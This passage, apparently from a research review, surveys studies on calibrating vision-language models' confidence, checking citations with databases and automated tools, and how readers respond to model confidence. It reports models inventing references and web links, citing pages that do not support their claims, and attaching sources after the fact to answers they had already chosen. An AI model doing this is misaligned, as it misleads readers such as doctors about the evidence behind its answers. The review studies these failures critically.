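The paper's text gives the original 8B model an ECE of 0.204, but the results for the individual benchmarks average 0.401. The best earlier method for the 4B model was the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, applied to image questions. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from reinforcement learning in general, and VL-Calibration adds two to three points. Its improvements in calibration and discrimination over the earlier method are larger. A 30-billion-parameter version reached an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.77.

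Asking for two separate scores while keeping the old reward left the 4B model's ECE almost unchanged, at 0.164. Adding the visual certainty signal reduced it to 0.121. It fell to 0.098 when training also penalized the least certain parts of the description slightly more after a poor answer. The way of combining the scores mattered too, since a plain average gave an ECE of 0.145.

The averages include some poor results. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model still had an ECE of 0.335, hardly better than the best earlier method's 0.340. The 8B model's ECE was 0.220.

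Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from one set of mathematics problems. The original 4B model's average confidence fell from 93% to 70%, while after training with VL-Calibration it fell from 83% to 22%. This is an improvement on models that confidently describe images nobody supplied. However, a missing image should be easier to notice than one smudged digit. When the trained model gave a wrong answer with a combined confidence above 40%, the most common cause was still misperception.

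### Training on noisy images

Confidence should also fall when the image is present but hard to read. Du, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) by adding increasing amounts of noise to the parts of an image that contained the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence hardly changed.

Their confidence measure comes from token probabilities, not from a number the model states. At each step, they take the average of −ln p over the most likely tokens. With two tokens, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 99% to 1% gives 2.31, so a higher value means more certainty. (One sentence in the paper describes the scale the other way round, but the reward and the examples treat higher values as more confident.)

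Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with an original image and a noisy copy. The reward is higher when the model answers correctly and when it is more confident on the original than on the copy. The reward also adds the model's rescaled confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong.

After training, noise lowered confidence by 1.39 instead of 0.32, on a scale where the paper's examples range from about 15 to 17. Hiding part of the image lowered it by 1.13 instead of 0.24. But calibration barely improved. On the original images, ECE fell from 0.65 to 0.62, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59.

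The reward may be part of the reason, because its calibration term is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model gives it a rescaled confidence q, the term averages pq − (1 − p)q, or (2p − 1)q. The best q is the highest possible when p is above 50% and the lowest possible when p is below 50%. A model that is right 70% of the time therefore gets a higher average reward by stating complete confidence than by stating 70% confidence.

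Du and colleagues then used the confidence to choose between answers. The model answers each question eight times, and more confident answers count for more in a vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, also votes and writes a critique, and then the smaller model tries again. A further check compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a noisy copy. The table gives accuracy on Math-Vision, a set of competition problems.

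| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% |
| Training only | 26.4% |
| Voting and checks only | 38.0% |
| Both | 42.4% |

The voting and checks produced most of the gain, and much of that depended on Gemini. On a smaller version of the test, accuracy was 44% with Gemini as the helper, 33% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its own helper, and 28% with an ordinary majority vote. These results support getting a second opinion more than they support trusting the trained model's confidence.

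### Checking each visual claim

Instead of retraining the model, Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, check the claims in its answer one at a time. Their method, TACO, has four steps:

1. A second language model, which doesn't need the image, turns the answer into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a truck?"
2. It rewords each question several times.
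3. The vision-language model answers every version while looking at the image, and the most common answer wins.
4. The second model rewrites the original answer to agree with these results.

The confidence in each claim is either the share of versions that get a "yes" or the sum of the model's probabilities for those "yes" answers divided by the total number of versions. If four of five versions get a "yes", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first method gives 0.8 and the second gives (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 5 = 0.66.

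On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, TACO reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 49.5% to 28.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 50.9% to about 37% for CogVLM2, and from 34.8% to 28.4% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But the corrected descriptions mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were in the images, and CogVLM2's average score on a set of open-ended questions fell from 2.71 to 2.59. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second model's rewriting can harm answers that were already good.

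These results measure the corrected answers, so they don't show whether claims with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. As with text, checking for agreement misses errors that the model repeats every time. The method also needs many model calls. Checking an answer with 20 claims, using five versions of each question, takes 100 calls to the vision-language model and 22 to the other model.

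### How much error remains on medical images

In 2025, Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, tried to correct models' confidence in their medical answers. They warned each model in the prompt that it would be punished for a confident wrong answer. In a follow-up message, they disputed the answer, asked for an explanation, or did both. Llama 3 8B, a text-only model, then read the exchange and assigned a new confidence. They tested four models on 1,179 closed questions from three datasets.

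| Model | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0.44 → 0.26 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.33 → 0.18 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.28 → 0.20 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.26 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

ECE falls by about 40% on average, but the new confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Lowering every score by a similar amount could have produced much of the improvement, and a hospital could do that more easily by recalibrating on labelled answers.

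In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) retrain the model. They present each multiple-choice question in four forms, combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answers each form ten times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its stated confidence. Another term in the training objective compares the forms. For example, if the model is right nine times out of ten with the real image and three times out of ten with the black one, its confidence should be 0.6 lower with the black one.

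This teaches the model how much the image contributes to its accuracy, but it does not require the model to base its answer on the image. If the model can guess right eight times out of ten from the options alone, training will teach it to state about 80% confidence even when the image is black. That confidence is calibrated, but a doctor would probably take it as confidence based on the scan.

The table gives results for MedGemma-4B, which the researchers trained on OmniMedVQA questions.

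| Test | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 71% → 81% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA (unfamiliar) | 46% → 46% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA (unfamiliar, hard) | 24% → 23% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Average | 47% → 50% | 0.416 → 0.155 | 0.55 → 0.69 |

Average ECE fell by 63%, but it rose on the questions most like the training data. One possible cause is a term that pulls confidence towards 50%, which the researchers added because the model's confidence otherwise drifted to extreme values. In one version, this term has a weight of 0.3 and the accuracy target 0.7. With those two terms alone, training favours a confidence of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%, for an answer that is always right. Such a model would be too cautious on easy questions, and its confidence would never reach a 99% threshold.

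On MedXpertQA, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Senoglu and colleagues attribute this to the low accuracy. If most of the right answers were lucky guesses, confidence scores could do little to distinguish them from the wrong ones. The lower ECE still helps, because a doctor would see low confidence for most answers, but it doesn't help her choose between them.

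*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes confidence in the reward for a medical model, and reports higher accuracy and lower ECE on three benchmarks than the methods it was compared with.

### Does confidence depend on what the model wrote?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that good calibration scores can hide a more basic failure. When a model describes an image, reasons about it and then rates its confidence, the rating should depend on that description and reasoning, but it may not. They tested whether it does in three ways, mainly with Qwen3-VL 4B before and after VL-Calibration.

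Researchers replaced only one part of a response, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the confidence scores from 0 to 10 before and after the change. Their measure of the difference is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows how often the difference was 0.1 or less, which they count as near-unchanged confidence. Its ranges cover four mathematics benchmarks.

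| Part replaced | Original 4B model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

For the visual description, the rise was much smaller in the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

The figures for the visual description are less damaging than they look. Yang and colleagues told the model that wrote the replacements to stay consistent with the image and keep the same answer, and confidence should stay the same if both descriptions are accurate. The comparison between the two models is also uneven. The original gives one score, but the trained model gives two, and they average the changes in both. If the visual score changes by 0.18 and the reasoning score by 0, the average is 0.09 and the case counts as near-unchanged. The results for replaced answers are more worrying, since different answers to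 a mathematics problem should usually get different confidence.

In another test, the researchers hid part of the description and reasoning from the step that produces the confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. This suggests the confidence doesn't depend much on what the model wrote. But the model still had the image, the question and the answer, and might have based its confidence on those.

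The researchers also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 23% of the original model's responses and 57% of the trained model's. They measured confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 79% of cases for the original model and 49% for the trained one, and it didn't consistently fall in either. It shouldn't always fall, because rechecking may correct a mistake. But if a model expresses doubt about its reading several times and then reports a confidence of 9 out of 10, readers have no reason to trust that score.

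### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues turn these tests into a measure, the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), which has two forms. TGS-self is the model's average confidence when it can see its own description and reasoning, minus its average when it can't. TGS-pair uses responses that another model wrote. It is the average confidence in sound responses minus the average in copies that each have one error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. Both scores range from −1 to 1, and a model that ignored the text would score 0.

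| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B | 0.432 | 0.54 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B after VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.76 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Original 8B | 0.402 | 0.56 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B after VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.77 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

These averages cover ten of the benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used. After VL-Calibration, the 8B model has an ECE of only 0.081, but its confidence is slightly higher without access to its own reasoning. For the 4B model, the negative TGS-self and the small fall in TGS-pair could both be due to chance.

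A low TGS-pair isn't always a fault. When the error is in the description or the reasoning, the answer is still right, so a model that rates only its answer could reasonably stay confident. This doesn't apply to VL-Calibration's visual score, which is meant to rate the description. Yang and colleagues used that score for the visual errors, which produced the weakest response. However, some of the errors were hard to find. In a sample of pairs, another vision-language model picked out the flawed version only 72 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

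### Calibrated on average, but for the wrong reason

Despite this objection, VL-Calibration's results remain valid for questions like those in the tests. The objection also does not show that confidence ignores the image, because the three tests change only the text. When Xiao and colleagues removed the image, confidence fell by 62 percentage points.

The objection does mean that we can't infer a careful check from a good score. Suppose a model reads printed results correctly 95% of the time and handwritten ones 60% of the time, sees both types equally often, and always states the matching percentage as its confidence. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.75, about the same as that of the trained models. Yet its confidence depends only on the type of document, so it will state 95% even for a printed 38 with a smudged first digit.

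Confidence of this kind should become less accurate when the questions change, and there is some evidence that it does. Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on MM-Vet and GQA, which ask about a wider range of images. The 4B model's ECE was worse than the original model's, at 0.35 compared with 0.32 on MM-Vet and 0.22 compared with 0.20 on GQA. The 8B model's ECE improved, but was still 0.34 on MM-Vet and 0.25 on GQA. AUROC hardly changed for either model. A hospital that wants to use such a model therefore needs to measure calibration on its own scans, and separately on the poor-quality ones.

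The evidence comes from small models and mostly from mathematics problems with a single right answer. Yang and colleagues also tested InternVL3.5-8B without calibration training and found similarly weak scores, but its language model is also from the Qwen family. Nobody has run these tests on the leading models of late 2026 or on long answers about medical documents.

### Swapping the image

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, test more directly whether confidence depends on the image. They ask a model the same question about a real medical image and about a replacement, also real, that has a different right answer. They keep the pairs on which the model is right about the original and wrong about the replacement. A pair scores 1 if confidence is lower for the replacement, 0.5 if it is the same and 0 if it is higher. In a strict version, they keep only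 pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both images.

The strict version fits the doctor's problem well. Suppose the model answers 88 for two scans, and only one of them shows 88. The question and the answer are the same, so a consistent difference in confidence must come from the scans. If confidence is lower for the scan with the wrong answer in 60 of 100 such pairs, equal in 20 and higher in 20, the score is 0.70. A model whose confidence doesn't depend on the image would score 0.5.

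Xie and colleagues also argue that training a model to answer and state its confidence at the same time can push the confidence towards 0 or 100%. They train the model only to answer, then leave it unchanged and fit probes to its activations just before and after each answer. In models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, they report better calibration and discrimination than with stated confidence, and the probes don't change the answers. The probes require access to the model's weights. The image-swapping test doesn't, so a hospital could run it on a commercial model using pairs of its own scans and the model's stated confidence.

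## Can citations be checked before anyone relies on them?

Software can usually establish whether a cited work exists by looking it up, so nobody has to rely on the model's confidence. Checking whether the work supports the claim is much harder. In a 2026 test of research agents, leading models almost always cited working links, mostly to relevant pages, but those pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. Automated checkers can catch most bad citations, but they also flag many good ones and tend to miss errors they share with the writer.

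### When a lookup can replace a probability

Checking most of the claims in the doctor's answer takes expert judgment, but a reference can be checked against a public record. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that publishers' databases hold the correct value of every field in a reference, such as its authors, year and DOI.

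Suppose the doctor gives the 2019 trial an 80% chance of existing and then searches a database for it. If she finds it, with the same authors and journal, she no longer needs the 80%. If she doesn't, the trial may be invented or the database may be incomplete. Assuming that the search never matches an invented work,

P(real | not found) = 0.8 × (1 − coverage) ÷ [0.8 × (1 − coverage) + 0.2]

Coverage is the share of real works of this kind that the database lists. If coverage is 95%, a failed search lowers the chance that the trial exists to 17%. If coverage is 40%, which might be realistic for hospital guidelines or local government reports, the chance is still 71%. A failed search is therefore strong evidence that a journal article doesn't exist, but weak evidence when the work is of a kind that databases seldom list.

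### From the reference to the claim

A full check has five steps:

1. Software extracts the reference and separates it into authors, title, journal, year and any identifier. This step cannot expose a false reference, but it can cause false alarms, for example when a line break in a PDF cuts a title in half.
2. It looks up the identifier, such as a DOI or PubMed number. This catches invalid identifiers and those that belong to another paper. It doesn't help with the many books and reports that have none.
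3. It searches bibliographic databases for the title and compares the authors, journal and year with the closest record. This catches most invented works and wrong details. It can miss an invented reference that closely resembles a real one, and it flags real works that no database lists.
4. It retrieves the work and finds the relevant passage, or the relevant region if the source is an image. This exposes references to pages or sections that don't exist. A paywall may limit the check to the abstract.
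5. A person or another model judges whether the passage supports the claim. Only this step catches unsupported citations. The judge can misread the passage, and a source that supports the claim may still be out of date or concern different patients.

Several free tools carry out the first three steps. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes one that searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and gives a result within seconds. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes another, which flagged most of a set of references confirmed to be fabricated, from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The few it missed each closely resembled one real paper.

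Books are harder to verify than articles. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, a study based on a dental exam, researchers fully verified about 62% of GPT-5's article citations in one condition, but only 36% of its book citations. Poor database coverage may explain part of the gap, though the book citations also contained more serious errors.

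### How often checkers flag real references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified all the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, invalid DOIs and works they could not trace.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | False alarms as a share of all flags |
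|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 53% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 49% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 69% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 53% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but also flagged half of the real references. Badalova and Mayr attribute such errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and limited database coverage, and recommend checking every flag by hand.

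A larger share of the flags would be false alarms in most real documents, because they have proportionally fewer problem references than this test, where almost a third had problems. If only 50 of 1,000 references were bad, RefChecker would flag about 530 at the rates measured in this test, and 91% of those flags would be false alarms. These rates are uncertain because one document contained 26 of the 33 problem references.

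### Correcting the details of real papers

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether models with web search can reproduce the details of a paper that the user has already identified. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and one or two authors of each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. For each paper, they asked for a BibTeX entry, a structured reference that academic writing software can read.

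The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. Errors tended to occur together. When the journal or conference was wrong, for example, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. If errors had been independent, only about 23% of entries would have been completely correct. More than half of the errors were omissions, and models invented only 1.8% of all fields.

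The table gives the share of fields that were correct for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, little-cited papers from 2015 to 2025, and new papers from 2025 and 2026.

| Field | Highly cited | Little cited | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Title | 91% | 74% | 72% |
| Year | 99% | 88% | 67% |
| Journal or conference | 97% | 88% | 67% |
| Pages | 93% | 75% | 41% |
| DOI | 90% | 73% | 52% |
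| All nine fields | 93% | 82% | 65% |

The models searched the web for more than 97% of the new papers, so the low accuracy comes mostly from not finding the right record or not copying it correctly. The author figures also count a citation as correct whenever the first author's surname matches. Requiring every surname to match lowers overall author accuracy from 91% to 80%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then tried to correct the entries with clibib, a tool that fetches a paper's record from the online service behind the reference manager Zotero, or from Crossref if that fails. They used it in two ways:

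- The model found an identifier through web search and called clibib while writing the entry. For GPT-5 and Claude, this raised field accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, but it also made 4.8% of the correct fields wrong.
- Software fetched the record after the model had written its entry, and the model then revised the entry to match. For all three models, this raised field accuracy from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of completely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It made only 0.8% of the correct fields wrong.

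The researchers conclude that it is better to separate searching from revising. However, the revision method looked up each paper with a link or DOI from the benchmark's own records, which ordinary users wouldn't have, so it didn't depend on the model to find the right paper. Much of the answer key also came from clibib, which favors both methods. The gain in ordinary use is therefore probably smaller than eight percentage points.

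Some errors remain even with these advantages. When the models called clibib themselves, 11% of lookups found nothing (18% for AI papers). Revision fully corrected 58% of the entries that had one or two wrong fields, but only 2 of the 14 in which at least three fields came from a different paper. This may be partly because the model is instructed to keep its own entry if the database record has a different title, which preserves the error when the model has chosen the wrong paper.

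### Asking the model who wrote the paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, looked for fabricated references without a database. They had each of six models write 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then asked the same model in three separate sessions who wrote each work. The model then compared each pair of answers and estimated how much the author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%.

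If two sessions give the same authors and the third gives entirely different ones, the overlaps between pairs of sessions are 100%, 0% and 0%, which average to a score of 33%. A low score suggests that the work doesn't exist. To test this score, the researchers searched the web for each exact title, a method that agreed with human experts on at least 99 of 100 references.

For GPT-4, the score had an AUROC of 0.88. Asking ten times per title whether the paper existed worked about as well (0.89). Asking about authors worked better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining both kinds of question worked best for each model. Results were worse for the smallest models.

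Like other checks based on agreement between samples, this one misses errors that the model repeats. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". The invented book therefore got a perfect score. The check can also reject a real but obscure paper because the model can't name its authors. This makes it weak for little-known works, which databases are also less likely to list.

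Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that searching a publication index would be more accurate than their method. The method is more useful as evidence that a model often has information that could reveal that a reference is fabricated, even though it presents the reference without a warning.

### Working links

Chatbots with search often cite web pages instead of giving full references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links from ten systems, mostly from 2025. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of links failed. The researchers looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and treated it as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. By this measure, 3 to 13% of all links were invented.

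The researchers consider this a conservative estimate, but it would also count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. Separating invented links from dead ones still helps to identify why links fail. The archive had no copy of any failed link from four OpenAI models, which suggests that these models wrote addresses without taking them from search results. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked.

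Models can remove most failed links if they have a tool to test them. When Rao and colleagues gave them one, the share of failed links fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's remaining links were invented, which is inconsistent with a total of 0.6%. The smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links failed.

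For 10 to 20% of the links, the tool couldn't tell whether the page existed, usually because the site blocked automated visits or required payment. Opening a sample of these in a real browser showed that 89% were live or merely blocked. Treating every uncertain link as false would therefore remove many good sources.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used their SourceCheckup system to test whether cited pages support medical answers (*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*). The system generates medical questions, splits a model's answers into separate statements, downloads the cited pages and has GPT-4 judge whether they support each statement. GPT-4's judgments matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time, according to the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024).

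GPT-4 with search did not invent any links, but the preprint reports that nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that its sources did not support. This measure is strict for long answers. If sources supported 94% of statements and errors were independent, 46% of ten-statement answers would still contain an unsupported statement. However, one unsupported statement about a dose may be enough to harm a patient.

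In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. They asked more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives their hallucination rates as 17% and 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, and dates the tests to May 2024. The results are evidence against the vendors' claims at that time, but they don't show how well the current products work.

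The errors also show why retrieval may not be enough. Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The case is real and did set that standard, so checking that the source exists and supports the claim would not catch the error. Magesh and colleagues explain that a search for similar wording can miss differences of time and jurisdiction. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore treats whether a source suits the user's purpose as a separate question from whether it supports the claim. For a doctor, a suitable source might be a current guideline that covers the patient's level of kidney function.

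### Citations from research agents

A research agent searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Software extracted each cited claim and opened its link. Another model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for five of the models.

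| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. The share of supported claims also fell when models could search more. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% to 17% as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have more material to combine, but they did not test this explanation directly.

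The scoring may make the models look worse at citing than they are. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and a citation at the end of a passage applied to every earlier sentence that lacked its own. A model that meant the citation only for the last sentence could therefore fail several times. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. The test also predates the leading models of late 2026.

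In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems. In each system, some agents search and summarize, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They counted a sentence as wrong if the material did not support it, or if the agent dropped a necessary citation or relied on uncited information.

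Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with error rates between 1% and 15%. Nvidia's AI-Q had an agent that summarized all the results of a search together, and 62% of that agent's sentences had errors. Single-document summaries may be more reliable because the agent cannot confuse one source with another, though the systems also used different models.

In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements and the rest were citation mistakes, so the sources often contained the information even when the citation was faulty. The researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it passages from the original sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points. The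 automated judgments matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### When the answer comes before the source

A citation can support a claim even if the source had no influence on the answer. A model may recall a dose from training and then attach a paper that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not actually used the cited document.

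A source that supports a claim is evidence for it, but it may be weaker evidence than it appears because the model could have ignored sources that disagreed. Suppose a dose stated by a model has a 70% chance of being right before anyone considers the citation. If the model reads the literature before answering, it might find support for 90% of right doses and 10% of wrong ones, so a supporting citation raises the probability to 95%. If the model chooses the dose first and looks only for sources that agree, it might still find support for 90% of right doses, but also for 60% of wrong ones, so the citation raises the probability only to 78%.

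A developer can look for post-rationalization by changing the source. If the passage gives a dose of 2.5 mg, the developer could change it to 5 mg and ask again. A model that still answers 2.5 mg and cites the edited passage did not take the dose from it. The test shows whether the model used the passage, but not whether it overlooked better evidence. A separate search for studies that contradict the answer would help find such evidence.

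### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose a set of answers has 1,000 citations, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker catches 90% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

- Of the 50 unsupported citations, it flags 45 and passes 5.
- Of the 950 good citations, it flags 47.5 on average and passes 902.5.

Of 1,000 citations, about 908 pass the check, and 5 of those are bad (0.55%), compared with 5% before the check. About half of the 93 flags are false alarms, but a person who reads all the flagged passages has to check 93 citations instead of 1,000.

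The result is much worse if the checker makes the same errors as the writer. Suppose both models misread the same kind of table, causing 20 of the 50 unsupported citations. The checker passes all 20 and catches 90% of the other 30, so 23 unsupported citations remain. The table also shows the case where half of the citations are unsupported, which is close to GPT-5.4's result in the test by Onweller and colleagues.

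| Situation | Unsupported citations before | Unsupported citations left | Share of passed citations that are unsupported | False alarms as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker makes separate errors | 50 | 5 | 0.55% | 51% |
| Checker shares 20 of the writer's errors | 50 | 23 | 2.5% | 64% |
| Checker makes separate errors, half of citations unsupported | 500 | 50 | 9.5% | 5% |

Running the same checker again would not solve the problem of errors it shares with the writer. Even if the second check caught 90% of the 3 other errors, about 20 bad citations would remain. A model from another developer might share fewer of the writer's errors, as Tan and colleagues found for repeated errors in short answers. But the overlap has to be measured on the checker's actual task, because a 90% catch rate on another writer's mistakes may not hold for this writer's.

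A hospital can estimate how many errors remain by having a person read a random sample of the citations that passed. A sample of 300 would contain, on average, between 1 and 2 unsupported citations if the checker's errors are separate from the writer's, and between 7 and 8 if the checker shares 20 of the writer's errors. Reading only the flagged citations would not reveal this difference.

Looking up a citation in a database is less likely to repeat the model's errors, because a bibliographic record doesn't depend on the model's memory. If someone reviews the flagged citations, lookups can remove nearly all fabricated references, wrong details and dead links for works that databases cover well. A reference to an unlisted work still needs an estimate of the probability that it is correct, or a search by a librarian. Judgment is also needed to decide whether a source supports a claim, so an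 automated verdict requires a calibrated confidence and a threshold that reflects the harm a wrong verdict could cause. If a treatment depends on the citation, the doctor should read the passage and make sure it applies to her patient, even when the checker has passed it.

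## Do readers notice and use a model's confidence?

Readers respond to how a model words an answer, but they are poor at telling which answers are wrong. In experiments with the public, readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, while the model's internal confidence reached about 0.75. People were more cautious when the wording was hedged and more trusting when an answer had a longer explanation or citations, even random ones. They checked the citations for only about one answer in ten. Court records show that some lawyers and judges also rely on sources they have not looked up.

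### Internal confidence and readers' estimates

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence with readers' confidence in its answers. They recruited 301 adults in the United States and gave each 40 questions. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

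In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' usual explanations. The table compares how well the two kinds of confidence identified correct answers.

| Model and questions | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did little better than chance, and their estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

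Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues drew them from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right could reasonably expect higher accuracy. But generally overestimating a model doesn't change how a reader ranks its answers, so it cannot explain the low AUROC, which reflects how little the explanations helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

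### Longer explanations and hedged wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to express that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Each explanation was long, short or without reasoning. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Wording strongly affected participants' estimates, which were lowest for answers that began "I am not sure" and highest for those that began "I am sure". Participants also had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning. Readers could likewise trust the doctor's answer about the blood thinner more because it includes reasoning and names a trial.

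The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the estimates from cases where the two matched, such as when the model had low internal confidence and the explanation said "I am not sure". In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. However, participants had seen sure and unsure wording regardless of the model's real confidence, so the result doesn't show how people would behave after weeks with a system whose hedges were reliable. They might learn to depend on the hedges, or stop noticing them.

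Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose their own answers, which were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and a warning that its answer was doubtful did not identify which of the other three options was right.

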